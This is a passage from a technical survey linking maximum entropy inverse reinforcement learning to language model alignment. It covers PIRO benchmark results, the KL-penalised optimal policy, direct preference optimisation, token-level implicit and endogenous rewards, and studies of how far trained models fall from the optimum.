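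Guided cost learning and its adversarial form both assume deterministic dynamics. With random outcomes, the transition probabilities still cancel in every ratio, so the adversarial paper argues in a footnote that the analysis largely carries over. But under the causal model, the log probability of a trajectory's actions also depends on how much better or worse the outcomes were than expected. A discriminator that contains only the return and a constant log Z has no term for this.

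Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Two actions may lead to the same next state with different probabilities, and the demonstrator may strongly prefer one of them. But g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) has the same value for both actions whenever they lead to the same next state.

In inverse soft-Q learning, estimating a nonlinear reward penalty from single outcomes introduces bias. Suppose Q(s, a) = 2, γ = 0.9, and the next state has a value of 1 or 3 with equal probability. The expected next value is 2, so the reward is 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2, and its square is 0.04. Using only the next state that occurred gives a reward of 1.1 or −0.7, and the average square is 0.85. A squared penalty estimated this way therefore penalizes actions for having uncertain outcomes.

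### Results from 2025

Chen and colleagues propose trust region reward optimisation, a theoretical method meant to make reward learning more stable. Each update holds the old policy fixed and maximises an approximate likelihood minus a penalty, Cε, where ε is the largest change in any reward. They prove that this difference is a lower bound on the new likelihood, so the likelihood never falls, provided the policy is always exactly optimal for the current reward.

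The guarantee is weak because the best update is always to leave the reward unchanged. If the largest change to any reward is ε, the approximation rises by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), while the penalty is at least 2|A|ε/(1 − γ)² because C is at least 2|A|/(1 − γ)². With two actions and γ = 0.99, the gain is at most 200ε and the penalty is at least 40,000ε.

The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces C with a coefficient that adapts during training. It runs several rounds of soft actor-critic, a standard entropy-regularised algorithm, between reward updates. The theorem does not cover this version, so the evidence for it is experimental.

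The table shows average returns over five runs. Each method learned from one demonstrated trajectory, or ten for the pen task. ML-IRL is an earlier method that alternates one round of soft policy iteration with one gradient step on the likelihood. HyPE is a competing method that does not use the maximum entropy likelihood.

| Task | Demonstrator | Generative adversarial imitation | Adversarial IRL | IQ-Learn | HyPE | ML-IRL | PIRO |
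|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 2,801 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 718 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,158 | 73 | 3,023 | 1,479 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 2,594 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 3,826 | 6,473 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Small maze | 35.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
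| Medium maze | 26.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Large maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Robot hand with pen | 1,062.5 | −8.7 | −593.9 | −751.9 | −866.7 | −251.2 | 254.0 |

PIRO exceeded the demonstrator's return on four of the five walking and running tasks. ML-IRL, which stays close to the original likelihood, reached 87% to 101% of that return on all five. This is good evidence that a sampled version of the 2010 learning loop, with a neural network reward, can work on high-dimensional control problems. The mazes and the pen task are much harder. PIRO was the best method on all four, but it reached only 24% of the demonstrator's return on the pen task and 35% in the medium maze.

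The older methods may be at a disadvantage in this comparison. Generative adversarial imitation matched its demonstrator on the humanoid in 2016 but scored only 9% of the demonstrator's return here. The two studies used different demonstrations and training budgets, and Chen and colleagues mostly kept the baselines' original settings. PIRO's lead on Hopper is weak evidence about reward learning because of the termination bias in that task. It is also slower, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14 for generative adversarial imitation.

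Chen and colleagues also added wind to a simulated moon landing and trained a policy there on a learned reward. The policy usually landed safely, but they don't report a success rate. Most of their evidence is therefore about imitation, and the returns in the table don't show whether the learned reward would be useful in other environments.

Several other methods do not use the exponential model of the demonstrator. Moment matching finds the reward that best separates the demonstrator's visits from the imitator's, and trains the imitator to close the gap. FILTER reduces the exploration needed by starting the imitator from states the demonstrator visited, and HyPE does so by mixing demonstrations into the imitator's training data. Another recent method matches successor features, which are predictions of the features a policy will encounter later. HyPE was the strongest method in the small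 maze apart from PIRO, and it beat both older adversarial methods on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. In the pen task, behavioural cloning had the best result after PIRO, scoring 44.1 without learning a reward.

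## The same policy in language model alignment

Developers of chatbots also use the soft-optimal policy, with a reward learned from people's opinions of whole answers. A language model is a policy that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. After training it to predict text and imitate good answers, developers keep a copy as the reference model π_ref. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers y to the same prompt x, and developers fit a reward model r(x, y) that predicts which answer people prefer. They then train the language model π to maximise

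E[r(x, y)] − α KL(π(· | x)‖π_ref(· | x)).

The penalty keeps π's answers similar to those the reward model learned from, and discourages π from giving the same high-reward answer every time.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Define

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α).

Solving this for r and substituting into the objective gives α log Z(x) − α KL(π‖π⋆). Only the KL term depends on π, so the optimum is π⋆. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) contains a version of this proof. The formula is the same as for Todorov's controller, with the reference model in place of the passive dynamics. If the reference were uniform over answers, π⋆ would be the ordinary soft-optimal policy.

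Suppose the reference gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 0 and 1, and α = 0.5. The weights are then 0.6 and 2.96 (0.4 × e²), so the optimal probabilities are 0.17 and 0.83. The better answer would have a probability of 0.45 at α = 5 and 0.9999 at α = 0.1.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as α approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward answers that the reference can produce. A language model gives almost every answer some probability, but that probability may be tiny. At α = 0.1, an answer with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ needs a reward 4.6 higher than all the others to reach a probability of one half.

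Computing Z(x) by listing every answer is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Developers therefore approximate π⋆, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers and makes the better ones more likely in small steps.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the sampling. Their method, DPO, starts by solving the formula for the reward:

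r(x, y) = α log(π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + α log Z(x).

The standard model of comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's rule for two options:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Both answers have the same prompt, so α log Z(x) cancels. Replacing π⋆ by the model in training gives the loss for a comparison in which someone preferred y_w to y_l:

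−log σ(α log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − α log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

In the example, a reward difference of 1 means that people prefer the second answer in 73% of comparisons. The average loss is lowest when the model's implied rewards also differ by 1. Probabilities of 0.17 and 0.83 give this difference, because 0.5 × [log(0.831/0.4) − log(0.169/0.6)] = 1. DPO therefore has the same optimum as the two-stage method. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and the step is larger when the implied rewards rank the pair wrongly.

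Although the policy is the same as in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem differs in several ways.

| | Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Demonstrations | Comparisons between answers |
| Behaviour when the reward is zero | As random as possible | The reference model |
| Fitting the reward | Alternates with planning | Usually comes before planning |
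| The exponential policy describes | The demonstrator | The model in training |

In the last row, the exponential policy follows from the training objective, and the assumption about people is in the Bradley–Terry model rather than in the policy.

The likelihood of a comparison has the same form as the trajectory model restricted to two trajectories. The person chooses between only two answers, so the normalizing sum is complete, unlike the sampled sums for robot arms.

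### Text as a deterministic MDP

DPO treats a whole answer as one action, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss for an MDP whose states are the texts so far and whose actions are tokens. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the transitions are deterministic and the trajectory and causal models agree. With γ = 1 and V = 0 at the end of an answer, the only change to the soft Bellman equations is a term for the reference model:

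Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′).

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, then exponentiates and normalises the logits to get probabilities. Since the optimal policy is exp((Q − V)/α), the model's logits are soft Q-values divided by α, up to a constant in each state. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. The same holds for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so this is no evidence that the model plans ahead or pursues goals.

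Adding up the rewards along an answer cancels the intermediate values:

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) = V(s₀) + Σₜ α log(π(aₜ | sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)).

V(s₀) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as α log Z(x) did. Each term in the sum on the right is an implicit reward for one token. It equals r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), which is the original reward plus potential-based shaping.

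For example, suppose the reference picks A or B as the first token, then one of two endings, with equal probability at each step. The good ending after A has a reward of 1, and everything else has zero. At α = 0.5, V is 0.48 at the start, 0.72 after A and 0 after B. The implicit reward is 0.24 for choosing A and 0.28 for then choosing the good ending, whereas the original reward was entirely on the last token. Choosing B has an implicit reward of −0.48. The total implicit reward for A followed by the good ending is still exactly 1 more than for an answer starting with B.

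The implicit rewards can therefore indicate which tokens made an answer better or worse, even though people judged only whole answers. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. A DPO-trained model gave low implicit rewards to the erroneous tokens, and the rewards for other tokens changed little. The evidence is qualitative and rests on a few examples.

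In another test, they searched for likely summaries by keeping several partial texts at each step. Under the soft Q reading, this amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five partial texts improved the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, but keeping more made the summaries worse and very long. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that trains token values directly. The algorithm reached about the same reward as PPO at the same KL divergence on summarisation and dialogue, even though the settings had been tuned for PPO.

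The derivation needs more care when a model talks to a user or browses the web, two uses that Rafailov and colleagues suggest. The next state then depends on a reply the model can't control, so the sum of rewards gains a luck term like the one in the likelihood of recorded trajectories. This term can differ between two conversations, so it doesn't cancel when they are compared. Applying the DPO loss to whole conversations may therefore credit the model for the user's helpfulness.

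### Inverse reinforcement learning on text

Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers maximises the likelihood of each token, which is behavioural cloning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with inverse soft-Q learning, which fits soft values to demonstrations. They rewrote that method's loss for one token as

−log π(a | s) + λ (log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′))²,

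where v(s) is the soft value computed from the logits. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the logits. The penalty links each token's probability to the logits at the next step, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. Each token leads to only one next state, so estimating the squared reward from a single outcome causes no bias here.

They fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarisation and school mathematics, and a PaLM 2 model on summarisation, mathematics and translation. Inverse soft-Q learning improved task performance slightly and made the T5 models' answers noticeably more diverse. On the smallest T5 model, an inverse soft-Q update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for ordinary fine-tuning and 451 for generative adversarial imitation. On the largest, the times were 1,355, 1,031 and 1,410 milliseconds respectively. Adding the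 model's own samples increased diversity further but barely improved performance. The small performance gain is plausible because a model that only adds tokens cannot undo a mistake. Generating a batch of samples also took longer than an update.

The learned rewards also correlated with output quality. On summarisation, the rank correlation between total reward and overlap with a human summary was 0.64 for inverse soft-Q learning and −0.05 for ordinary fine-tuning. The corresponding correlations were 0.43 and −0.05 on translation, and 0.17 and −0.02 on mathematics. The inverse soft-Q figures come from a version that also trained on the model's own samples, which Wulfmeier and colleagues found important for consistent correlations.

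*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the original idea of feature matching. It trains a model so that the features of its generated text match those of reference answers. In the paper's experiments, this was as accurate as reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, without needing a reward or a checker, and it also predicted text better. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats a model trained on human feedback as the demonstrator and uses a maximum margin method to estimate the reward used to train it.

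*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) relates next-token prediction to models that score whole answers. An energy-based model gives answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to exp(R(x, y)), which is the trajectory model. The paper shows that token rewards r and logits q correspond one to one through q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), a soft Bellman equation. Computing r from q takes time proportional to the length of the answer, but computing q from r takes exponential time in general.

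If the functions are unrestricted, fitting either model by maximum likelihood gives the same distribution. Next-token training can therefore, in principle, produce a model that takes every possible continuation into account when choosing its first token. But the logits must summarise all those continuations using only the text so far, and the theorem does not show that training will find such logits. Blondel and colleagues also prove that, for answers of up to T tokens, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most 2T times the largest error in any logit. With 1,000 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, this bound is 20, which guarantees very little. In tests on tiny synthetic models, where they could compute Z exactly, the two kinds of model reached the same loss.

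### Rewards read from a model's logits

If logits are soft Q-values, a reward may be available without collecting preferences. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply the soft Bellman equation to the logits of an existing model π̂ and get

r̂(s, a) = α log π̂(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

This is called the endogenous reward. Summed over a whole answer, it equals α log π̂(y | x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so it ranks two answers to the same prompt in the same order as their probabilities under π̂.

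On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models choose the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2%. The best of four trained reward models averaged 70.1%, and the best of three methods that prompt the same language model as a judge averaged 64.6%. The endogenous reward did well on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%) but was not much better than guessing on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). Its ranking of answers also depended on the instructions, with accuracy on academic preferences of 76.9% under instructions to judge as an academic and 30.4% under instructions about entertainment.

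Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Training on this reward adds no outside information about which answers are right, but it makes already likely answers more likely, which may explain the gain. With a KL penalty of weight β towards the same model, the best policy is proportional to π̂(y | x)^(1 + α/β). If α = β, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. This can help a model that often strays from the question. In Li and colleagues' example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one answered clearly.

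Li and colleagues' theoretical case for the improvement is weaker. They prove that the original model's shortfall is at most of order H²ε and the trained model's at most of order Hε, where H is the length of the answer and ε is the largest error in any log probability. Comparing two upper bounds does not prove that the trained model is better. The theory also assumes that a soft-optimal expert wrote the training text, which is a poor description of text from the internet. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the assumption as one of near-optimal demonstrations. Li and colleagues also prove that a second round of training brings no further gain, and warn that a model could reinforce its own biases.

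*LC-ERD* (2026) restates the proof behind the endogenous reward and uses the reward to train models to reason. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that using a model's own log probability as the reward for open-ended writing favours trivial text. It corrects this by comparing a model fine-tuned on good writing with a general one, so that text is not rewarded just for being predictable.

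### How far trained models fall from the optimum

DPO and the two-stage method are equivalent at their exact optima. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tested how close training gets to the optimum, using a model that wrote film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure both reward and KL divergence directly. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. The two methods have the same objective, so most of that gap must come from PPO's optimisation. On summarisation, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. These experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters.

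Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compared trained models with the exact optimum. If a fraction p of people prefer y_w, the Bradley–Terry reward difference is log(p/(1 − p)), so

π⋆(y_w | x)/π⋆(y_l | x) = (π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α).

They used this to calculate how often the optimum would give the preferred answer the higher probability. The table shows the median over a range of α. "Per token" means they adjusted the probabilities for answer length.

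| Model | Trained | Optimum | Trained, per token | Optimum, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The trained models were 19 to 59 percentage points below the optimum. Part of the gap arises because the calculation of the optimum uses people's opinions of the test pairs themselves, whereas the models had to generalise from other data. But Chen and colleagues report that accuracy can be low even on the training data, and that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly. They do not treat ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, since a model can write good answers without correctly ranking answers written by others.

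Even the exact optimum can make the worse answer more likely. Suppose the reference gives the better answer a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9, with a reward difference of 1 and α = 0.5. The optimum then gives the better answer a probability of only 0.45. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and the two-stage method are equivalent only when the optimum makes the better answer more likely. That conclusion is too strong, because Z cancels whatever the reference is, so both methods have the same optimum of 0.45. Their example does show that this optimum may not be what developers want. They propose adding a constraint that the preferred answer must be more likely.

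With limited data, the two methods can give different results. If every recorded comparison of a pair favours the same answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implied reward difference grows, whatever α is, as with the driver who always took one road. This is common because most preference datasets contain only one opinion per pair or report only the majority's choice. DPO also does not directly constrain answers outside the dataset. If no comparison includes a third answer, the loss is the same whether the model gives it a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. A separate reward model would at least give that answer a score, though the score might be wrong.

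During DPO, the probability of the preferred answers often falls, which is odd but consistent with the theory. If π_ref has learned to imitate those answers, their average implicit reward is −α KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative once the model has moved away from the reference.

### What implicit rewards leave open

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward, α log(π/π_ref), can represent any reward on whole answers, up to a constant for each prompt. That constant doesn't affect the policy or comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but it does affect comparisons across prompts. An answer with an implicit reward of 2 is not necessarily better than an answer to a different prompt with an implicit reward of 1. This may help explain why rewards from ordinary fine-tuning had almost no correlation with quality in Wulfmeier and colleagues' tests, which pooled many prompts, but ranked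 answers fairly well in Li and colleagues' tests, which compared answers to the same prompt.

Rewards for individual tokens are ambiguous in the same way. Adding a constant to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged but moves endogenous reward from one token to another. Dividing the policy's probabilities by the reference model's, as DPO does, removes this ambiguity because the constants don't affect probabilities. The resulting token rewards still depend on the reference model, so they measure how training changed the model's choices, which may differ from what people value in each token.

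An implicit reward can also generalise badly even though it can represent the right answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with explicit ones, which a linear layer computes from the language model's internal representation. Both kinds can be trained with the same data, loss and underlying model. The implicit rewards tended to generalise worse, especially to unfamiliar kinds of text, mainly because they relied more on superficial features of the tokens. A paraphrase of an answer can therefore have a very different implicit reward from the original.
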